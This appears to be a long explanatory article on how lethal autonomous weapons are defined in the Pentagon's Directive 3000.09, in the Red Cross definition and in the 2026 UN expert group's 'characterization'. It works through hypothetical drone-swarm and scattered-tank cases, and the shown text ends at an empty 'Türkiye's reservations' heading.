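# Lethal autonomous weapons: what the term means, how autonomous differs from automatic, and the fear of a "flash war"

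## Background: how a weapon comes to strike a target, and why the definition is disputed

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Selecting a target means determining which particular object or person to attack, and engaging it means applying force to it, for instance by firing or detonating. Diplomats at the United Nations call these weapons lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. The US military has had a written policy on them since 2012, and governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014, for most of that time without an agreed definition. In July of this year, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there was still no agreement on what the term means. A group of government experts adopted a common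 description in September, but states have not yet decided whether to base any binding rule on it.

Much of the disagreement is about how much of an attack a machine must carry out before the word "autonomous" applies.

### From search to strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US military's manual on targeting, breaks an attack on a fleeting target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Someone or something has to detect an object, identify it, track it as it moves, select it for attack, engage it, and assess whether the attack worked. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, a name that also appears in the title of The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a commercial reprint of the doctrine. The wording of the steps goes back to October 1996, when General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, predicted that it would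 become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The remark became an unofficial Air Force slogan, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

Each step contains smaller ones. In his 2014 essay *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Paul Scharre, who had helped shape the Pentagon's policy, also lists cueing a target to an operator, aiming, ranking targets by priority, timing the shot, homing in, and detonation. One of his examples shows how thoroughly people and machines already share these jobs.

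A fighter pilot is about to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. Radar detects the aircraft, and a computer identifies it as a possible target and passes the information to the pilot, who never gets a picture of it. The pilot considers its altitude, its speed, whether it answers an electronic signal as friendly aircraft do, and what else is going on in the area. The pilot then decides whether to attack this aircraft, or this group of aircraft, and launches a missile. After launch, the missile steers and detonates itself, and the pilot cannot call it back. Some missiles of this kind are launched without data on a particular aircraft. They fly to a set point, switch on a seeker, and home in on whatever fits their settings. The pilot can control what they hit only by choosing the moment and direction of launch so that nothing but the intended aircraft is in the seeker's view. Afterwards,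 people and sensors establish what the missile hit.

Machines carry out most of the steps in this attack, but Scharre classes it as under human control because a person chose the target. The US Department of Defense, the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, a UN special rapporteur and the International Committee of the Red Cross have likewise singled out selecting and engaging targets as the functions that matter, and the Red Cross calls them the critical functions. But they do not all define "select" the same way. The Red Cross definition, as reproduced in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022), counts searching, detecting, identifying and tracking as selecting, along with the final choice. By that definition, the fighter's radar and computer do part of the selecting, even though the pilot makes the final choice.

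Machines have done some of these steps for a long time. Homing torpedoes date from the Second World War, and nearly every military now owns homing munitions of some kind. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported in 2017 that technology that lets a weapon acquire targets on its own has existed since the 1970s. It found that these systems still had limited perception and that their performance dropped quickly in more complicated surroundings.

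### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the machine does its part, then waits for a person before going on. With a human on the loop, the machine carries out the task by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it carries out the task and nobody can step in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for US legislators, matches these phrases to the categories of US policy. "In the loop" corresponds to a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. "On the loop" corresponds to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and "out of the loop" to full autonomy.

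"In the loop" and "out of the loop" mean little unless the task is specified. The pilot above is in the loop for the choice of target but out of the loop for the missile's flight. As Scharre points out, a toaster also has nobody in the loop once the lever is down. The same is true of a landmine, which differs from a toaster in its task and the harm it can do.

Supervision by a human "on the loop" is also weaker than it sounds. Some air defence systems have a wartime mode in which they fire at any incoming threat that fits their settings while an operator watches. The operator can shut the system down, but may not know anything is wrong until it has fired at the wrong target. Militaries accept this because rockets and missiles can arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, so the alternative is often no defence at all. When Scharre was writing, militaries used such weapons only to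 protect crewed vehicles and ships and fixed, staffed sites.

### How the debate began

Scholars were already arguing over autonomous weapons in the early 2000s, some defending them and others calling for a ban. Two documents published in November 2012 intensified the debate. On 19 November, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School released *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on developing, producing or using fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. On 21 November, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy on such weapons announced by any country, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013).

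Both texts dealt with weapons that select and engage targets without a person, but they drew opposite conclusions. The Pentagon did not forbid such weapons, though several news reports said it had, and it does not forbid them now. It set out rules meant to reduce "unintended engagements", uses of force that harm people or things the operators did not mean to hit, and to limit the damage when they happen. A notice by the Federation of American Scientists quotes the causes the drafters had in mind, including coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy hacking and unforeseen situations.

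In April 2013 a coalition of civil society groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and in May Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killing, called on states to adopt national moratoria. Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* records that in November 117 states agreed to hold a meeting of experts. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* (2013) reported that France's ambassador had proposed three days of informal talks and that the states extended them to four. They met in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014. Scharre found the discussion serious and thoughtful, but with "a strong sense of confusion" about its subject. The words "autonomous robot" could bring to mind a household vacuum cleaner or the Terminator.

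### The forum and its rule of consensus

Those 117 states were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons they judge excessively injurious or indiscriminate. The parties can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and supporters of a binding treaty want one on autonomous weapons. In 2016, after three rounds of informal meetings, the parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any party to the convention may take part, as Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* explains, and delegations speak for their governments. From 2024 to 2026 the group spent thirty days in formal session on a single evolving draft.

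Both bodies decide by consensus, so a single party can block a proposal by objecting. This also affects the drafting. The draft that the CCW GGE (2025) was considering last December included the proviso that nothing had reached consensus until everything had, so any delegation could reopen a settled paragraph while another remained unsettled. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which covers a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the result was no delegation's preferred outcome.

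The rule had a greater effect at the review conference in November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led the push for a binding protocol, and the coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. Opposition from states including the United States and Russia was enough to block this. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the 128 parties settled instead for having the GGE draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, with states deciding only afterwards whether it will be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted it.

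The rule can still be defended, because a treaty that the main military powers stayed out of would not restrict their weapons, whereas Russia, China and Britain all welcomed the September report in Geneva. But the rule also lets the states with the most to lose from a strict definition hold out for a loose one.

### What hangs on the definition

A ban covers only the weapons that fit its definition, and some official definitions are so narrow that a treaty using them would prohibit almost nothing. Taddeo and Blanchard collected twelve, published between 2012 and 2020. China's 2018 definition lists five basic characteristics, including that nobody can stop the device once it has started. Read strictly, this excludes any weapon that can be switched off. Britain's definition from the same year required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", a capacity that Taddeo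 and Blanchard thought machines were very unlikely to acquire. The campaign group Article 36 pointed out that a British promise not to develop such weapons could therefore sound progressive without constraining Britain at all.

Taddeo and Blanchard concede that definitions aimed at the future may help regulation get ahead of technology, but they object that such definitions draw attention away from weapons that exist or soon will. Some thirty states had endorsed a pre-emptive ban by August 2020, but without a shared definition it is hard to say what they had endorsed.

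A definition can also be too wide. Scharre objects that homing munitions would fail some proposed standards of "meaningful human control", although every major military uses these munitions and nobody was objecting to them. States that own such weapons have reason to resist a text that might outlaw them. Norway addressed this in 2017 by setting apart weapons already in use that are highly automatic but operate within tight limits of space and time. That protects existing air defences, but it makes the definition depend on how tight those limits must be.

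Even whether autonomous weapons exist depends on how the term is defined. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2013 that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist. A year later, Scharre named at least two lethal weapons that selected and engaged targets on their own. One was the Israeli Harpy, which circles over a wide area searching for enemy radars and dives into one when it finds it. The two disagreed little, if at all, about how the Harpy works. But because it attacks radars, someone who thinks of an autonomous weapon as a machine that hunts people could reasonably exclude it.

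Inside the US military, the definition decides how much scrutiny a weapon gets. Weapons that fall under the directive's special review need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and another approval from three senior officials before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any such waiver. The Pentagon must also report to Congress each year until the end of 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, so the definition also affects what Congress is told. The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unguided munitions and mines, the Congressional Research Service notes, so a mine needs no approval under these rules even though it goes off with no person involved.

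Negotiators can make a broad definition easier to accept by first describing a class of weapons and then deciding separately which of them to ban, restrict or leave alone. The GGE's discussions moved in that direction as early as 2017, when the group encouraged efforts to develop a working definition that would not settle in advance what a future rule would cover, though some delegations thought even that premature. Negotiators using this approach still need a definition that distinguishes one weapon from another.

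The first question is what "select", "engage" and "autonomous" mean, and whether these terms can distinguish an autonomous weapon from an automatic one. The second is whether machines could escalate a conflict by reacting to one another before anyone can stop them, if opposing forces both let machines select and engage targets because people are too slow.

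## The standard definition, word by word

Most writers quote the definition in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The latest public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, "once activated", it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator." The definition does not require artificial intelligence. Garamone (2023) reported for the Pentagon in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that officials expected AI to play a growing part in weapons but did not expect every autonomous weapon to use it. As the Congressional Research Service points out, the categories depend on the operator's role, not the weapon's sophistication. This means that a crude weapon can be autonomous and a very advanced one can fall outside the definition.

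### What the words cover

"Once activated" sets the point after which human action counts as further intervention. The directive's glossary doesn't define activation, which could mean switching the weapon on, launching it, or turning on one of its functions. Suppose a crew switches on a missile battery at dawn, and at noon puts it into a mode in which it fires without approval. The change of mode counts as further intervention if activation happened at dawn, but not if it happened at noon. Noon is the more sensible choice, because the change of mode removes the crew from the choice of targets. The directive gives this reading some support. It requires clear procedures for operators to "activate and deactivate system functions", so activation can apply to a single function as well as to a whole weapon.

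"Select" causes more trouble. The political scientist Heather Roff has objected that it may mean no more than "detect". For example, some weapons carry a stored description of a radar signal and attack whatever emits it. When the sensor registers a match, the weapon attacks without comparing one target with another, so calling the match a selection may only be another way of saying detection. If detection is enough, many devices with a sensor and a trigger select their targets, including mines.

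The Pentagon does define "target selection", and its definition has moved towards Roff's reading. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) defined selection as the "determination" that a target is to be engaged. The 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target "for engagement". But a semi-autonomous weapon is also allowed to identify potential targets by itself, so only the words "for engagement" now distinguish selection from that permitted task. Those words are enough if a person has to approve the target before the weapon fires. Without that approval, identifying a target is the last step before the attack, so detecting and selecting amount to the same thing.

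Roff's objection therefore seems right about what happens inside the machine. But it weakens the definition less, because we can instead ask whether an operator picked out this particular object or only a description that it happened to fit. We can answer that even if the machine only compares signals. In the radar example, the operator chose a description.

"Engage" has no glossary entry either. The directive covers lethal and non-lethal force, and "non-kinetic" force such as jamming, so an autonomous weapon under US policy need not be able to kill anyone. It also has rules about completing an engagement within a set time and area, and about terminating one, which means that an engagement has some duration. A person may still have time to stop a diving drone after the engagement has begun.

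The phrase "without further intervention" means that the weapon can fire without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and able to stop it. The directive explicitly counts operator-supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon. Tan presents semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and autonomous weapons as three levels, which is convenient but hides the fact that the second is a subset of the third.

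An "operator" is a person who operates a platform or weapon system. The term is narrower than "human" because it excludes the engineer who wrote the radar description and a commander who orders the mission but does not run the weapon. The 2023 text shortened the 2012 text's "human operator" to "operator", but the meaning is the same because the glossary in both defines an operator as a person. The Congressional Research Service's briefing of March 2026 still uses "human operator".

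### What the 2023 revision changed

Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision to reporters, called it "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense (2023). Scharre (2023), in notes comparing the old and new texts, also found many minor edits. The revision kept the core definition almost word for word, but some of the surrounding changes affect which weapons the definition covers and what rules apply to them.

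| Matter | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Target selection | A "determination" that a target is to be engaged | The "identification" of a target for engagement |
| Specific target group | The text used the phrase without defining it | A discrete group; a class or model of target does not count |
| Semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform that loses contact | The design must prevent it from selecting and engaging new targets | No such rule |
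| Supervised weapons exempt from senior review | Local defence of crewed platforms and staffed sites, never selecting people | The same defence against materiel targets, plus networked defence and the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | Not mentioned | Senior review, unless an exemption applies |

Dropping the rule on lost contact may have little practical effect, though it looks like the most serious of these changes. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that broke the rule needed senior approval. A weapon built to start choosing targets when its signal drops has an autonomous mode, so under the 2023 text it generally needs senior approval too. But designers no longer have a plain sentence on what a drone must not do when its link fails, which happens constantly where there is jamming.

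The wider exemption matters more. In 2012 it covered only the defence of places and vehicles with people in them. Now a supervised weapon that protects an uncrewed boat can also skip the senior review, as long as the weapon attacks objects and not people. The revision also created a working group of officials to support the reviews. Scharre notes that one of the group's main purposes is to advise parts of the department on whether a weapon needs approval. The Pentagon evidently doesn't expect its staff always to be able to classify a weapon from the directive's text alone.

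### The two neighbouring categories

The Department of Defense defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator must keep control over which targets to attack.

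An autonomous weapon is defined by what it "can" do, which is select and engage targets by itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is defined by what it "is intended to" do, which is engage only targets the operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets, but whose users always choose for it, fits both definitions. In practice the Pentagon resolves the overlap by looking at intended use. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if its makers do not intend it to work autonomously in any mode, and commanders may not later use it that way or modify it to do so without approval.

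The category also includes missiles that find their target only after launch, like the one in the fighter pilot's attack described earlier. They qualify if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker, when it switches on, has only the selected targets in view. The directive states no minimum probability. Under this clause, whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the crew uses it, so a missile fired carelessly could fall outside the definition even if an identical one fired with care would meet it.

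A "specific target group" is a discrete group, such as one particular formation of tanks or one flotilla of ships. "Any tank of this model" does not count. Without this limit, an operator could "select" every enemy tank in a country, launch a thousand drones, and still call the drones semi-autonomous.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". That wording allows for some damage before the operator does so, and the directive does not specify how much time the operator must have to react.

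### A tank formation that scatters

Tan tests the idea of a specific target group with a hypothetical attack. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to strike it. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. Tan thinks that letting the drones search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment. If the drones then attacked unlawfully, it would also be unclear whether the commander who approved the original target was responsible.

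Suppose ten tanks can each travel 30 kilometres an hour, and they scatter as soon as the reconnaissance aircraft sees them. If the brigade launches the drones twenty minutes later, each tank could by then be anywhere within 10 kilometres of the starting point, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones take another twenty minutes to arrive, the area will be four times as large.

When the operator chooses the formation, a human has clearly selected the targets. This remains true if the tanks stay together and the drones divide them up among themselves, because ranking and homing in on selected targets are permitted tasks. It also remains true if the tanks scatter but a reconnaissance aircraft has tracked each one without a break, because the drones can then attack the same ten tanks that the operator picked.

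If tracking fails, the drones can no longer tell which tanks the operator chose. All they have is a description of a tank and a boundary on a map. Selection passes to the machine only when a drone fixes on one tank because it matches the description, which tanks outside the formation would also match. That happens after launch and before the dive, possibly without anyone in the brigade being able to observe it.

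A reasonable objection to this answer is that if the area holds no other tanks, any tank the drones find must be one of the ten, as the operator wanted. The directive already allows this kind of reasoning for missiles that lock on after launch. But then the weapon's category depends on which other tanks are nearby. If the area holds two other tanks of the same model, and the drones are equally likely to find any of them, the chance that the first tank found belongs to the formation is 10 in 12, or 83%. With thirty others, it is 25%. The drones and their software are the same in both cases, and the directive sets no threshold at which the operator's selection stops counting.

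It does require a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended to either end the engagement or get further input from an operator. Whether scattering triggers that rule depends on what the commander intended. The area limit would not trigger it, since Tan's swarm could stay inside its boundary throughout. And if the enemy is jamming the radio link, the weapon cannot reach an operator, so the only compliant course may be to give up the attack. Tan recommends that the Pentagon say more precisely how tightly an operator must define a group.

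### The same drone on either side of the line

In Tan's hypothetical case a weapon changes category during one flight. Three existing systems show how setup and procedure can have the same effect.

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition made by the US company AeroVironment, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. According to Tan, people still did most of the flying and gave up control only for the final dive. This use is semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target and the weapon only continues to pursue it. The weapon would become autonomous if someone gave it software to find its own target after losing the link, though the final dive might look the same from the ground.

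The Altius 600 and 700, drones made by the US company Anduril, come closer to being autonomous weapons because they can already recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that when an Altius finds a potential target, the operator has to decide whether to attack it, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in use. Tan warns that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win contracts, which is a reason to classify a weapon by whether an operator must approve its attacks rather than by its label.

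In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukrainian quadcopter drones struck airfields deep inside Russia. Operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones' software let them adjust course after losing the signal, identify and rank targets, and detonate on impact. If an operator had chosen a group of aircraft before the signal dropped, a drone that ranked the aircraft in that group was doing what the directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to do. If the signal had dropped before the operator chose a group and the drone had picked an aircraft anyway, it would have been acting as an autonomous weapon. Parked aircraft are an easier case than moving tanks because they are likely to be where the operator last saw them.

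All this makes the line hard to check from outside. A 2021 United Nations report raised the possibility that a Turkish drone, the Kargu-2, had attacked retreating forces in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a person is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes. Examining another Kargu-2 could show what the model can do, but not which mode the drone in Libya was in that day or who had chosen its target.

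### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Both versions of the directive require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." This cannot mean that a person must approve each attack, although people often read it that way. The standard applies to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and the directive defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without such approval. The directive also sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons, a procedure that would have almost no use if every attack needed a person's consent.

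The Congressional Research Service explains that the judgment concerns how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander might exercise that judgment by studying an area, finding no civilians there, and sending a weapon to search it for an hour. A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of judgment could vary between weapons, situations, and even functions of a single weapon.

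In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. The statement could be true in the weak sense that a person always activates the weapon, but most readers would not understand it that way, and in that sense it would be true of almost any weapon.

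One argument for a flexible standard is that a ship under missile attack and a drone searching a town need different amounts of human attention. A single fixed rule would probably be too strict for the ship or too loose for the drone. The standard also includes some specific requirements. Before troops receive an autonomous weapon that requires senior review, officials must verify that operators understand how it works and what its limits are, can readily read its displays, and have clear procedures to turn it off.

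The main weakness is that outsiders cannot tell how officials apply it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. The department was still disclosing little in June 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Tan reads the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. That may be true, but the text does not establish it. Such a weapon needs senior approval, and the public has no reliable way of knowing whether anyone has given it.

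### How the Red Cross definition differs

The Red Cross counts a weapon as autonomous if it can select and attack targets, which it calls the "critical functions", without human intervention. The Pentagon's definition is similar, and both cover a weapon that roams an area and attacks what it finds. They differ on what a person must have done for a weapon not to count as autonomous.

The Red Cross counts the steps leading up to the final choice as parts of selecting, so it matters whether a weapon has to do all of them or only some. If some are enough, a missile that tracks a target its pilot has chosen might qualify, along with most homing munitions. If the machine must also make the final choice, the definition is close to the US one. In a 2021 position statement, the Red Cross emphasized the user's knowledge. The weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile,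 so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, or exactly when and where. By that test, the drones hunting for scattered tanks are autonomous. A missile that finds its target after launch may be too, though the Pentagon would call it semi-autonomous and rely on the crew's procedures.

The Red Cross definition also has no list of exclusions like the directive's, so it doesn't exclude mines. And it has no separate category based on how the maker intends people to use the weapon. An Altius that can attack alone but waits for approval is a harder case for the Red Cross than for the Pentagon, because the definition fits what the weapon can do but not how it is actually used.

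The definitions differ because they serve different purposes. The Pentagon needs to know which projects must go to senior officials, so it can exempt familiar weapons and sort the rest by intended use. The Red Cross is concerned with what happens to people when a sensor reading triggers the use of force, and exempting familiar weapons would be arbitrary for that purpose. The narrower US definition is easier to administer, but also easier to evade by relabelling a product. The drawback of the Red Cross definition is that it includes weapons few governments would agree to give up.

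### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It ordered the Pentagon to issue an updated directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The directive had no fixed revision cycle before this, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

No revised text appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, though one may exist. The Pentagon must by law notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, but that notice is not public. The 2023 definitions are therefore the latest ones publicly available.

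The memorandum does not define an autonomous weapon or indicate how the definition should change. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI systems that are reliable and controllable. It uses "controllability" to mean the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. Both an operator-supervised weapon and one that does not need a person to authorise each shot could meet that description. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon, questioning whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks to US troops and asking how the new text would prevent friendly fire. Horowitz was less worried. He told NOTUS that the 2023 text was meant to adapt to new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, though he thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law.

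Much of the pressure for a new definition comes from software that does not fire anything. Decision-support systems propose targets to people, and the directive covers only weapon systems. CSIS argues that the software running through the whole kill chain should itself count as a weapon system. A House committee's defence bill would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change". The definition also has commercial consequences. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March, after the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.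 The scope of such a safeguard depends on whether software that chooses targets for another system to attack is part of the weapon.

A pending U.S. Senate bill, S.4697, would put a definition of semi-autonomous weapons into law. It keeps the directive's wording but requires that a "human operator" has "previously selected" the targets. The added word "previously" would rule out any claim that an operator can approve a target after the weapon has engaged it. It would not settle the case of the scattered tanks. The operator there did choose the formation beforehand, but it is unclear whether the tank in the drone's camera was ever part of it.

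## The wording governments agreed at the United Nations in 2026, and its rivals

On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a description of these weapons in paragraph 25 of its report. Like the Pentagon's definition, it depends on whether a machine picks the target and attacks it without a person. But the two texts treat a weapon's intended use differently, and they can differ on which equipment counts as part of the weapon. Delegations worked on the wording for two and a half years, and the chair was still suggesting changes to the paragraph on 31 August, according to a document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

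### Paragraph 25

The main sentence of the agreed wording describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and of causing loss of life by doing so, without "intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, called the formula a mixed success because it is detailed but leaves key questions open.

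Three sub-paragraphs qualify the main sentence. The first half of sub-paragraph (a) keeps a system in the category even if people set the range of possible targets, or their characteristics, in advance. Without it, a government could argue that its weapon selects nothing because an engineer wrote the target profile. The second half excludes a system if people have determined the specific target or group of targets. Sub-paragraph (b) is about effects and relates mostly to the dispute over the word "lethal". Sub-paragraph (c) leaves states free to reach a different understanding later.

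That last provision helps explain why delegates call the text a characterization rather than a definition. A definition in a treaty determines which weapons a rule covers. Paragraph 25 describes what the delegations are discussing while they decide whether to have a binding rule. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, many delegations thought in September 2025 that a working definition was enough for the group and that negotiators could decide the details later. Calling the text a characterization also made agreement easier, since a state can accept a description without accepting that it creates any duty.

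### Two verbs or three

Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, traced the wording through the successive drafts. The main changes were these:

| Text | How the parts belong together | What the system does by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 conclusions | A weapon system, with no mention of components | "identification, selection or engagement" |
| August 2024 | The same | "identify, select and engage", or support these tasks |
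| November 2024 | An "integrated combination" | "identify and/or select, and engage" |
| May 2025 | A combination, with small changes | "select and engage" |
| December 2025 | A "functionally integrated combination" | "identify, select, and engage" |
| June 2026 | Weapons and "functionally integrated" components | "identify, select, and engage" |
| September 2026 | Weapons and components "operating together" | Is capable of all three |

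If a definition joins identifying, selecting and engaging a target with "or", as in 2019, a weapon qualifies by doing any one of these without a person, so a missile that only homes in on a target its pilot chose might count. Using "and" excludes any weapon that leaves one of the three tasks to a person. The November 2024 draft, on which the group had provisionally reached consensus according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), was a compromise that required the weapon to engage the target and to either identify or select it.

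In May 2025 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, removed "identify", reasoning that selecting a target already includes identifying it. Many delegations liked the shorter text because it offered fewer loopholes. Others replied that identification and selection are separate phases of an attack, and feared that the shorter text would blur the line between autonomous weapons and weapons the group was not discussing. The Red Cross then proposed restoring the verb, although its own definition had treated identification as part of selection since 2015. It also proposed defining "identify" as scanning the system's surroundings and matching a person or object against a stored profile. The verb returned in December without this definition.

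Restoring the verb could have made the category too narrow, since people always do some of the identifying when they write a target profile. So the December draft added the sentence that now opens sub-paragraph (a). At the next session, in March 2026, some delegations complained that this sentence made the category too broad and would include fire-and-forget and homing missiles. The sentence excluding targets that people have chosen was added to the draft on 5 March.

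Sari thinks the group should have kept to two verbs, "select" and "engage". He finds at least five meanings of "identify" in its debates: detecting that something is there, confirming that it is the intended target, matching it to a profile, writing the profile beforehand, and judging that the target is lawful. People do some of these tasks even when the weapon is autonomous. He also argues that the choice between joining the verbs with "and" or "or" hardly affects which weapons the definition covers. If a machine identifies and engages while a person selects, the person has chosen the target, and sub-paragraph (a) already excludes the system. If people did all the identifying and a machine made all the choices, the system would be hard to operate, and the machine would in effect be carrying out human findings.

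This seems right for most weapons. The Israeli Harpy, for example, performs all three tasks on any ordinary reading. The hard case is a system whose operator approves whatever it proposes. If that final approval counts as selecting the target, the system falls outside the category. Delegations that opposed "and" raised this objection, and Sari accepts that it is a valid concern. He proposes reading "select" broadly, to cover the whole process of narrowing down targets. But that only helps if negotiators then settle how much of the process a person must carry out.

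The adopted sentence has another gap, which has drawn less attention. A draft from September 2025 covered systems that act "once activated" and without a human operator "in the execution of these tasks", but the adopted sentence contains neither phrase. On a very literal reading, a soldier who launches a drone has intervened as a human being operating the system, and nothing in the main sentence rules that out. Nobody is likely to insist on this reading, because it would leave no weapons in the category. The word "further" in the Pentagon's phrase "further intervention" avoids the problem.

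### Capability, and the targets people choose

Before the group adopted the paragraph, in den Bosch read several understandings into the record. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them. He added that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, and that delegations had proposed tests of that kind but the group had not adopted them.

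A test of purpose would have excluded a weapon whose makers describe it as semi-autonomous, whatever its software could do. It might also have excluded air defence guns, on the argument that they exist to destroy missiles and only incidentally threaten pilots. The test of capability covers both. It also departs from US policy, which classifies semi-autonomous weapons by intended use. The drawback is that officials have to find out what a system could do, including in modes its owner has promised never to use.

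Delegations had also asked what a "specific group of targets" was. In den Bosch answered that it was a group that the people planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation they have identified. A category of targets is not a specific group, so if people name the category and the system works out which objects in it to attack, the system still falls within the characterization.

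This gives a fairly clear answer to Tan's case of the scattered tanks. The exclusion applies while the drones are pursuing the formation the brigade picked. Once they lose track of it and search an area for anything that looks like one of those tanks, they are choosing within a category, so it no longer applies. The chair's wording also counts choices by planners and commanders, so the exclusion covers a target that headquarters chose even if the drone's operator had no say in it. The Pentagon's wording refers to an operator.

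The exclusion fits poorly with the test of capability because it depends on how a weapon's users choose to employ it, which can change from one attack to the next. For example, a crew might have a drone that can hunt for missile launchers by itself. On Monday they send it against one launcher they have located, and on Tuesday they send it to search a valley for any launcher. Sub-paragraph (a) seems to exclude the drone on Monday, even though its capability is the same on both days. In den Bosch asked delegations to read the main sentence and the sub-paragraphs as a single package, and the natural result is that the exclusion prevails for Monday's attack. That works for rules on how soldiers use a weapon, but less well for rules on how a state develops or buys one, because officials have to apply those before any attack takes place.

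The understandings show what the group meant by its words at the time, and no delegation challenged them when the chair invited comments. But they are not part of the paragraph, and negotiators who want a different meaning can point to sub-paragraph (c).

### Türkiye's reservations

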